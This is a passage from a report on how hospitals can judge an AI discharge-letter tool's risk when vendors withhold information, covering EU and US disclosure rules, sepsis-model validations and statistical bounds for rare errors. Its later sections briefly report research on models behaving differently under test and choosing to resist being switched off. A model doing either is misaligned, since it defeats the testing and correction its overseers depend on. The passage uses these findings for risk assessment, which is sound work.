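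Developers are therefore fairly open about the rules customers must follow, but much less open about what customers would need to estimate harm. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a buyer cannot tell how much of a score comes from memorised answers. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results when the model came out. All 13 kept a public log of changes, but six had no published system for numbering and retiring versions, which can make it hard for a vendor to know which version it is using.

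The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has declined. The comparison is shaky because 55 of the 100 items were new in 2025, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several stricter. Half as many companies submitted reports as in 2024. Cases where a company stopped publishing something are firmer evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the energy and emissions from training its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

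The Index also has limits as a guide for buyers. It covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, which newer ones have since replaced, and it does not count what a vendor may learn under a confidentiality agreement. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part.

### The reasons for withholding, and what they justify

Developers have several reasons to keep information to themselves, and each covers some of the missing items better than others.

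Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold a model's weights and the details of its training. A rival with a copy of the weights could sell the same service without paying to develop the model. IBM put the cost of one fairly small model, with 8 billion weights, at $10 million, and the largest models cost far more. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold a list of known failures. A competitor would gain little from learning that a tool omits dose changes, though the vendor might want to keep this from customers to protect sales.

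The security argument also applies mainly to the weights, because anyone who steals them can try to remove the model's safeguards. There is a case for keeping test questions secret too, so that they stay out of training data. A developer can still describe what it does without releasing either. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index explained how they protect their weights from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

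Privacy is the strongest reason not to share medical test data. A vendor that tested its tool on one hospital's notes cannot simply give those notes to another hospital. It could still publish error rates by ward and length of stay, as long as it merged any groups so small that a patient could be identified.

Copyright gives developers another reason for secrecy, one that mainly protects the company. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright lawsuit, and a developer that lists its sources may be giving evidence to the next claimant. Wan and colleagues say such lawsuits discourage developers from disclosing training data. They also suggest that companies publish less about risks than about capabilities because good test scores attract customers, whereas a published risk could help an injured customer to sue. A hospital therefore has no reason to treat a developer's silence as a sign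 that there is nothing to report.

Documentation also takes staff time. One company told the Index's researchers that its team was too busy to prepare a report. Another said this sort of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but the Index's three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

In a long supply chain, the hospital's vendor may lack the information itself. It cannot pass on the training data of a model it rents, and the model's developer may have bought some of that data, or rented its computers, from other companies under contracts that forbid disclosure. The Index allows for this by letting a company earn the point if it states that it lacks the information and names the party it depends on. A hospital could ask its vendor for the same statement, because an answer such as "the developer has not told us" at least shows which questions remain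 open and who might be able to answer them.

IBM earned all 34 points for openness about what went into its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues infer that openness depends mostly on how much a company chooses to prioritise it. That is probably true in part, but commercial pressure may explain more of the variation than they allow. IBM sells modest models to businesses that want documentation, and it has less to lose from openness than a company with a leading model. Wan and colleagues also note that developers are least open about the models thought to have used the most computing power.

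None of these reasons is a strong objection to giving a customer a list of known failures, results by patient group or advance notice of changes. A vendor can usually provide these without exposing its weights, training data or anyone's medical records. They are also the easiest information for a hospital to use.

### What the AI Act requires

Most AI risk management is still voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues, although a few jurisdictions are starting to require some practices by law. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure at two points in the supply chain.

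Under the first duty, in Article 53, the model's developer must provide documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems, such as the hospital's vendor. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, its architecture and number of weights, the length and format of its inputs, and the type and origin of the data used to train and test it. The documentation must also give the vendor a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

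The developer must record evaluation results, which Annex XII does not list, in a fuller file that it gives to the EU's AI Office or national authorities if they ask. Article 53 gives the hospital no right to see this file or the Annex XII documentation, though the hospital can read the summary of training content that the developer must publish. The summary might show that the developer used medical websites, but probably not whether the training data included discharge letters from heart patients.

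Article 13 applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. It requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, known or foreseeable risks, and measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people and relevant information about its training and test data. A hospital with such instructions could ask why a figure for long stays was missing.

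Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must also suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. They have to describe who is likely to be affected and how they might be harmed, using the information the provider supplied under Article 13, so the assessment will lack detail if the provider's instructions do.

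Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Who informs or assesses | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 and Annex XII | Model developer informs vendor | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
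| Articles 13 and 26, for uses listed in the Act | Provider informs deployer; deployer monitors | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 26, for AI in regulated products | The same | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 27 | Deployer assesses effects on rights | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

The delay did not affect the AI Office's full enforcement powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026, as ComplexDiscovery had expected while the amendment was awaiting publication. If a model developer gives a vendor no Annex XII documentation, the vendor can therefore already complain to an authority with the power to act.

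A vendor that lawfully sells the first copy of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### Would the hospital receive the instructions?

A public office that uses AI to decide who qualifies for welfare benefits would normally be covered, because the Act lists that use as high-risk. The office should receive instructions under Article 13 and carry out an assessment under Article 27 from December 2027.

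The hospital's position is less certain. Drafting discharge letters is not on the list, so the tool would be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. The vendor may well argue that it is only office software. If the vendor is right, Article 13 will never apply. If the tool is such a device, Article 13 will apply from August 2028, but Article 27 still will not, because it covers only the listed uses.

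Even then, the instructions might follow different rules. The European Union's amendment lets the Commission limit Article 13 and other requirements for regulated products, including medical devices, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply.

The amendment does strengthen the vendor's position if its tool is high-risk. Article 25 will require the vendor and the model's developer to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the developer will provide, and authorities can fine companies that don't comply. Article 25 also covers companies that turn someone else's system into a high-risk one, for example by giving it a new purpose. The original provider must then tell the company about known limitations and failure modes and give it targeted access for testing. However, the provider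 can avoid this duty by clearly specifying, for example in its terms of use, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### The American rule on source information

In the United States, hospitals have had a right to some of this information through the certification of medical record software. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified products.

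Since January 2025, companies whose certified software offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, have had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these cover, including who built and who funded the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, its training data, its performance, and how the developer will maintain it. The companies also had to apply risk management to the tool. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the information had to be in plain language and accessible from within the software.

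The requirement is about to end. On 26 October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the programme, finalised a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it eliminates these "model cards". The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, on 27 December, with some parts following on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it kept the plan to remove the model cards. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final version as significantly scaled back.

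ONC argues that the rule reduces the burden on software companies and gives them more time for their customers' needs. When it proposed removing the model card requirement, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The objection has some force, because model cards can't protect patients if no one reads them. But the requirement was less than a year old at the time, which is little time to show a clinical benefit. The people most likely to use the information are also the staff who choose a tool and check on it later, rather than doctors at the bedside. The projected saving of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost.

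An American hospital with the discharge tool might not have received the information anyway. The duty applied to tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, and the fictional vendor sells its tool separately. A tool that drafts letters might also not have counted as predictive. The table compares what each set of rules provides when it does apply:

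| Missing item | Annex XII, for the vendor | Article 13, for the hospital | US source attributes, now ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Their number only | No | No |
| Training data | Type, origin and selection | Where appropriate | A description |
| Test data and results | Description of the data, not the results | Expected accuracy, by group where appropriate | A description of the data, and performance |
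| Known failures | Limitations of the model | Known and foreseeable risks | Known risks and limits |
| Notice of changes | Up-to-date documentation | Changes planned when the provider first had the system assessed | How the developer will maintain the tool |

None of these rules would give the hospital the tool's omission rate on its own notes. At best, it could expect the provider's rate on other notes and enough description of those notes to judge how closely they resemble its own. Under HTI-5, American vendors can still supply this information voluntarily and hospitals can still require it by contract, but a large hospital group will find such a contract easier to negotiate than a small rural clinic will.

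### Open weights, closed data

Five of the 13 companies in the Index published their models' weights for anyone to download. A vendor that builds on such a model can keep the same version for years and run it on the hospital's own computers, so that no notes leave the building. The hospital would still depend on the vendor to report changes to the instructions and filters, but the model itself would change only when someone replaced it.

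Publishing the weights does not reveal the training data. The Index awards five points for properties of the data: its size, languages and subject areas, outside access to it, and whether outsiders could reproduce it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned one point, for disclosing the size. AI21 Labs earned none. IBM earned all five and was the only company of the 13 to release code that others could use to train and run its model. A hospital that knows only the size of a model's training data cannot tell whether the data included any discharge letters.

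Open developers are also not consistently more transparent about other matters. Two of them, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 points across the whole Index, but the other three averaged 30, below the average for all 13 companies.

The EU AI Act exempts developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence from providing the Annex XII documentation, unless the model is among the most capable, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". These developers must still publish the summary of training content. If the vendor's tool is high-risk, Article 25 will also require a written agreement with the model's developer, because the exemption for free components does not extend to general-purpose models. It is unclear how this will work when the vendor has downloaded the weights from a public website and never spoken to the developer.

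### What the hospital knows and the developer does not

Deployers also have information that developers lack. In the Index, IBM and Writer said they do not know how heavily their business customers use their models, or for what, because the customers do not tell them. No company published detailed figures on how much people use its main model. Wan and colleagues single out Anthropic for its openness about usage. But the analysis they cite covers a million consumer conversations and would not show how a model is used inside a hospital's record system.

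At the fictional hospital, the evidence of errors is divided among different people. Of 20,000 drafts a year, 400 omit an important change of medicine. Hospital doctors notice and correct 360 of these. The other 40 go out in signed letters, where a family doctor, a pharmacist or the patient catches 32 and nobody catches the other eight.

The hospital can learn about the 360 corrections if it saves both the draft and the signed letter and somebody compares them. It will hear about the 32 errors caught later only if the people who caught them report back. If the hospital shares no notes or corrections, the vendor and the model's developer learn about none of the 400. They may take the lack of complaints as a sign that the tool works well, even though doctors are correcting its drafts.

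The hospital also has information that isn't in any draft. For example, its managers know that one ward is short of staff on Fridays, that doctors sign twenty letters in the last hour of a shift, or that many patients have no family doctor to catch a mistake. Even if the developer published its weights, data and test results in full, it would still have no basis for the last three figures in the estimate.

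Combining error reports could help both hospitals and the vendor. If the tool makes a particular dangerous error in one discharge out of 10,000, a single hospital will get about two such drafts a year and may treat them as unrelated. A vendor that receives reports from 100 hospitals of the same size could have up to 200 examples, enough to look for a common cause and warn every customer. Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to pass relevant monitoring information to the provider, but a doctor who fixes a draft before signing it may see nothing to report.

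Privacy law limits what the hospital can send the vendor. The European Union's amendment allows deployers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data, such as patients' ethnic origin, to look for bias if they cannot do so with other data. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the sensitive data. A hospital that found more omissions in letters about one ethnic group therefore could not send the vendor the records behind the finding, but it could report the error rates for each group.

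## Can a deployer estimate the likelihood of harm from its own tests?

A hospital that gets no weights, training data or test results from its vendor can still run the discharge tool on its own patients' notes and have doctors check the drafts. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) argue in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* that this is enough for a useful assessment. They compare it to a home inspection, in which an expert judges a house without knowing much about how it was built. The assessor needs only black-box access, ideally with test inputs that resemble those the model will receive in use. More access, for example to the training data, could allow more thorough measurements.

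This is a good argument, because the hospital cares about what the tool does with its notes, and a count of bad drafts measures that directly, whatever happens inside the network. Nobody else has better test material than the hospital's own notes. The sample can also be small for common errors. If 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen drafts omit an important change of medicine, the hospital can estimate the omission rate at 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. At five minutes a draft, one doctor could check them all in a little over two weeks.

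### Hospitals that checked their sepsis alarm

The best-known hospital test of a vendor's model supports Piorkowski and colleagues. In 2018 Epic Systems, which also makes the discharge tool used in Groningen, released a model that warns staff of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019.

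Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient with the condition than to one without it. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only about 12% of them involved sepsis.

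The researchers could find this gap using only the model's scores and their own records, but to explain it they needed to know how Epic had built the model. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute IHPI, reports that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by clinicians' responses, such as an order for antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by flagging patients whom staff already suspect have sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US health authorities' and left out scores from after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

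Later studies found similar results for this version of the model, with large differences between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65. Across nine hospitals in one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital that relied on another hospital's test could therefore have badly misjudged how well the model would work for its own patients.

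Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adapt to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It beat the first version at all of them, and its AUC was roughly what Epic had reported (0.83 to 0.86) or better. But the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases differed widely:

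| Health system | AUC | Score that caught 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases than it intended. The model was already in use during the study, so its alerts may have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to define sepsis. That would have made the model look more accurate than it was, but sepsis rates did not change after its introduction, which makes this somewhat less likely.

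Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided this problem by testing the second version at three hospitals near Boston while staff could not see its scores. They used the form of it that Epic had not adapted to those hospitals. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one, when they took the highest relevant score from each stay. It fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they judged predictions hour by hour. The hourly figures are probably closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert. A hospital that runs its own test therefore also needs to choose a measure that fits the decision it faces.

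These tests were possible because sepsis is common and eventually shows up in the hospital's records. They measured how well the model predicts sepsis, but Wong, Currey and colleagues point out that their study was not designed to find out whether the model changes how many patients die.

### What 3,000 clean drafts prove

Serious harm from a discharge letter is much rarer than sepsis. The invented estimate for the fictional hospital is one case in 50,000 discharges, so a test may well find none.

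Suppose the vendor delivers an improved version of the tool. The hospital's doctors check 3,000 of its drafts for errors that could seriously injure a patient, and they find none. Let p be the chance that a draft contains such an error. If the drafts are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. The hospital can then ask how high p could be before a clean result would be surprising. By convention, statisticians draw the line at a chance of 5%:

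(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, for use with samples of more than 30.

After 3,000 drafts with no harmful errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1%. A group of ten such hospitals with 200,000 discharges a year in total could not rule out as many as 200 harmful errors a year. The real number may be far lower, but if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, or 20 errors a year across the group, the test would still find no errors 74% of the time.

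| Clean drafts | Upper bound on error rate | Harmful errors a year that the group cannot exclude | Checking time at five minutes a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 | 2,500 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2 | 25,000 hours |

The last row corresponds to a rate of 1 in 100,000, which Pieces Technologies advertised for severe hallucinations. Checking the number of drafts in that row would take one doctor about 14 years, and the fictional hospital would need 15 years to discharge that many patients. If the doctors found a single harmful error, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n, and they would need about 470,000 drafts to show the same rate.

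Published test results often don't include an estimate of how much they could vary. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed fairness tests of AI hiring tools and found no estimate of variability 75% of the time. They illustrate the problem with an American guideline that treats hiring as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. A tool with an expected ratio of 85% looks acceptable, but if the ratio varies a lot, it may often fall below 80%.

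The hospital can learn more by measuring each step that leads to harm separately, because each step is more common than the harm itself. Under the original estimate, 5,000 discharges would produce about 100 drafts with an omission. Doctors would miss ten of these omissions, two of the ten would also go unnoticed later, and the expected number of injuries would be 0.1. The hospital could estimate the omission rate well, but it would have only ten missed omissions for estimating how often doctors miss them.

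The hospital could get more cases by planting omissions in drafts, provided that someone corrects them before the letters go out. If doctors missed 20 of 200 planted omissions, the miss rate would be 10%, with a confidence interval of about 6% to 15%. The hospital has few records of its own on the last two steps, which mostly happen after the patient has gone home.

### What the bound takes for granted

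The rule of three requires independent cases, and 3,000 drafts may provide far fewer than 3,000. Suppose the doctors check ten drafts for each of 300 patients. If errors depend almost entirely on the notes rather than on the random choice of words, the hospital has only 300 independent cases and its bound is 1%. It can check for this by comparing the drafts for each patient. A harder problem to detect is that the vendor may have adjusted the tool's instructions until it handled sample notes from this hospital. A clean result on those notes would then be weak evidence about new ones, and the vendor may be the only one who knows which notes it used.

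The test cases also have to represent the patients the tool will serve. A random sample of last year's notes is sensible but will contain few unusual patients. If 1 patient in 1,000 has a transplanted kidney, a sample of 3,000 will include about three of them. Three error-free drafts are compatible with an error rate of up to 63% for that group. If the vendor disclosed that the tool had trouble with transplant patients, the hospital could look for a few hundred of them in its older records and test the tool on those records.

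Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warned that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another. At the time, nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. The results for the sepsis model suggest that this is still hard.

The bound also assumes that the tool stays the same. If the vendor changes the model every six months, the fictional hospital will discharge 10,000 patients with each version. Even if doctors checked all those drafts and found no harmful error, the bound would never fall below 0.03%, or six errors a year. The hospital could use some of this evidence for the next version if it knew what had changed, but the vendor may have no duty to tell it.

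Correcting an error also changes the tool. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could be worse than the old one by any amount. They see a long run without failure as the only way to become confident in the repair. A hospital that finds a harmful error and gets the vendor to fix it would therefore have to start much of its count again.

Finally, the bound assumes that the doctors notice every harmful error. If they notice only half, it doubles to 0.2%. Omissions are especially easy to miss, because a letter can read well with a paragraph missing. The hospital could plant errors to measure how many the doctors catch, but the result would cover only the kinds of error it thought to plant. Error reports from the vendor's other customers could suggest more kinds. The bound could also be wrong if the model behaves differently when its input looks like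 a test, though real notes sent through the usual software should contain few signs of one.

### Failures too rare to wait for

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies the same arithmetic to a much stricter target: flight software that may fail in no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just met this target would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Observing one failure would take more than a million years on a single test computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers running in parallel.

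Testers usually fix the faults they find, so they could measure how quickly the software improves and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

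Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain cause failures less and less often. In tests of one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

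Self-driving cars pose a similar problem. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that such cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than American drivers, who were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The figure follows from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and this assumes that nobody changes the cars' software in the meantime.

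Butler and Finelli concede one exception, which is that testers can show very high reliability for a system that receives few inputs in use if they can test it much faster than those inputs arrive. For example, if the system handles one input a month and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the testing that needed more than a million years for flight software would take 16 days.

The discharge tool looks like such a system. The hospital needs about 55 drafts a day, but if each takes ten seconds, 100 parallel requests could produce 300,000 drafts in just over eight hours. However, as Butler and Finelli also note, somebody has to check whether each answer is correct, and this often takes much longer than running the program. A second AI model could do the checking, but then the bound would depend on how many errors that model misses, and the two models might well overlook the same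 ones. The hospital would also need 15 years of notes, and it no longer treats patients or writes notes as it did 15 years ago.

### What earlier evidence is worth

The rule of three does not account for anything the assessor knew before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that this wastes useful information. In their example, a contrast agent that radiologists have long used to make scans clearer causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's rate, 12 times the old agent's rate, even if experts have no reason to expect the new agent to be so much worse.

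Bayesian statisticians first express their existing beliefs about the rate as a probability distribution. Winkler and colleagues use the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which carries about as much information as seeing *a* reactions among *a* + *b* patients. After *r* reactions in *n* new patients, the distribution becomes Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*). Suppose an assessor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky. These beliefs correspond to Beta(0.042, 27.96). After the 167 patients without a reaction, the distribution becomes Beta(0.042, 194.96), and the assessor can be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the earlier bound.

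The hospital can use the same Bayesian method to estimate how much testing it could save if it had prior evidence. When a = 1, the bound is about 3/(n + b), so b counts as extra clean tests. If the hospital had prior evidence worth 27,000 clean drafts, its own 3,000 would lower the bound to 0.01% instead of 0.1%, and its doctors would save 2,250 hours of checking. The evidence might be test results from hospitals with similar notes, the error record of the previous version, or proof that the software compares every dose in a draft with the medication list. Most of it would have to come from the vendor or the model's developer.

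It also makes the result depend heavily on that information. Winkler and colleagues show that, when a test finds no failures, even starting distributions meant to be neutral can give very different answers. For the contrast agent, the bound ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. A vendor selling its tool has a reason to overstate how many clean tests its evidence should count as, and the hospital's own clean results would do little to expose the exaggeration.

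Flaws that rarely cause failures are particularly hard to rule out by testing. For the hypothetical System B, 500 clean tests were almost conclusive because its possible flaw would have caused frequent failures. If the discharge tool has the same 10% chance of a hidden flaw, but the flaw causes a harmful error in only 1 draft out of 10,000, 3,000 clean drafts lower that chance only from 10% to 7.6%. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not enough for the most critical software.

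Using the upper bound can also be less cautious than it seems. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at about 2%. Winkler and colleagues used all the available information and put it at about 5%. The high estimate of false positives had made the disease seem less likely. A hospital could make a comparable mistake if it compared the tool's upper bound with its doctors' average error rate, because it might then reject a tool that is probably safer than they are.

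### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Recording each test as a pass or a failure discards information about near misses. A language model that gives a safe answer may still have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a dangerous one, because it chooses words at random. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this chance for each question in a test set and uses the highest values to forecast the risk of a dangerous answer across many more questions.

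The researchers convert each question's chance p of a bad answer into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They plot the ten highest scores, each against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. Under extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, these points should lie close to a straight line. The researchers can then extend the line to estimate the highest chance of a bad answer among, say, 100,000 questions after testing only 1,000.

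One experiment used questions designed to get Claude models to explain how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the highest risk among 90,000 questions, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, the typical error was a factor of about 50. An underestimate could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

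In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues gave models a role, such as sales or medical assistant, and had them choose between two actions. They forecast how many roles would lead a model to make a bad choice, such as resisting being switched off, even though none in the sample had done so. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 12,000 for the simpler method. A factor of 11 is still a large error for a hospital, since it is the difference between two injuries a year and 22.

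The method also has limits that matter outside a laboratory. The researchers extrapolated to question sets at most 1,000 times as large as their samples, and they drew both from the same source. In real use, people may ask new kinds of questions, and attackers can change their approach after a failure. Each forecast also depends on only ten results, so a different sample can change it considerably. OpenAI's simulated deployments avoid artificial questions, but they require records that a hospital can't access.

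Some testers deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail. Jones and colleagues note that such a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong inputs.

To use the forecasting method, the fictional hospital could generate 100 drafts for each of 1,000 patients and count how often each patient's drafts omit a changed dose. Doctors would need more than 8,000 hours to check them all, so a program would have to check most of them. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this work by using the probabilities that the model gave to particular words, but the vendor's tool may show the hospital only the finished draft. If the vendor has also switched off the random choice of words, all 100 drafts for a patient will be the same. Each patient's measured chance of an omission will then be either 0% or 100%, so the hospital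 will have no near misses from which to forecast.

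## How does missing knowledge limit confidence in a safety claim?

The fictional hospital's doctors checked 3,000 drafts without finding a harmful error, which put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate. That bound depends on five assumptions: the drafts were independent cases, the vendor had not tuned the tool on the same notes, the notes resemble those of future patients, the tool stays the same, and the doctors noticed every harmful error. The hospital cannot confirm all five by itself, so it has to judge how far to believe a claim that depends partly on things it doesn't know. Engineers in other industries use safety cases to make such judgements.

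### The parts of a safety case

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write that offshore oil and the railways followed after their own disasters. Regulators had found it hard to write detailed rules for fast-changing industries, so they set goals instead and left companies to argue that they had met them.

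*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the claim that the case has to establish, which for the hospital might be that no more than 1 draft in 1,000 will contain an error that could seriously injure a patient. The scope could be the current version of the tool, used on the adult wards during 2027. The evidence is the record of the 3,000 checks. The argument, which includes the five assumptions, explains why that record supports the claim. Reviewers start by presuming that the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against the claim.

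A safety case does not replace an estimate of how errors lead to injuries. Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases do not try to cover every path from hazard to harm. The hospital's claim, for example, covers errors in drafts but not what the family doctor does next. Touzet and colleagues argue that risk models should inform safety cases.

The probability in the claim, 1 in 1,000, is separate from the hospital's confidence that the claim is true. For example, System B has a 10% chance of a flaw that makes it fail 1 time in 100. Someone who claims that B fails at most 1 time in 1,000 should be 90% confident, because the claim is true only if the flaw is absent. Looking for the flaw would move that confidence towards 0% or 100%, but would not change the 1 in 1,000 in the claim.

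The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby build this separation into a method for writing and checking safety cases. In their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the claim can include chance variation, for example by stating a failure rate. Critics then explore missing knowledge by looking for defeaters, specific doubts that would undermine a step in the argument if true.

### How a missing fact becomes a defeater

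Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use three names for defeaters. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, an undermining defeater challenges the evidence, and an undercutting defeater challenges the step from the evidence to the claim. The hospital's short argument is open to all of them:

| What the hospital doesn't know | Possible defeater | Type | Who could settle it |
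|---|---|---|---|
| What other customers have found | Another hospital found 12 harmful errors in 4,000 drafts | Rebutting | The vendor |
| How many errors its doctors overlook | The doctors missed half of the harmful errors | Undermining | The hospital, by planting errors |
| Whether the model has changed | The vendor replaced the model after the test | Undercutting | The vendor |

In Assurance 2.0, the people who build an assurance case first write a positive argument, in which each step follows logically from the ones below it and strong evidence supports the lowest claims. Critics then search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and the builders try to answer them or change the system. Finally, somebody lists the remaining doubts and decides whether the risk they pose is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe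 the goal as "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would change the decision.

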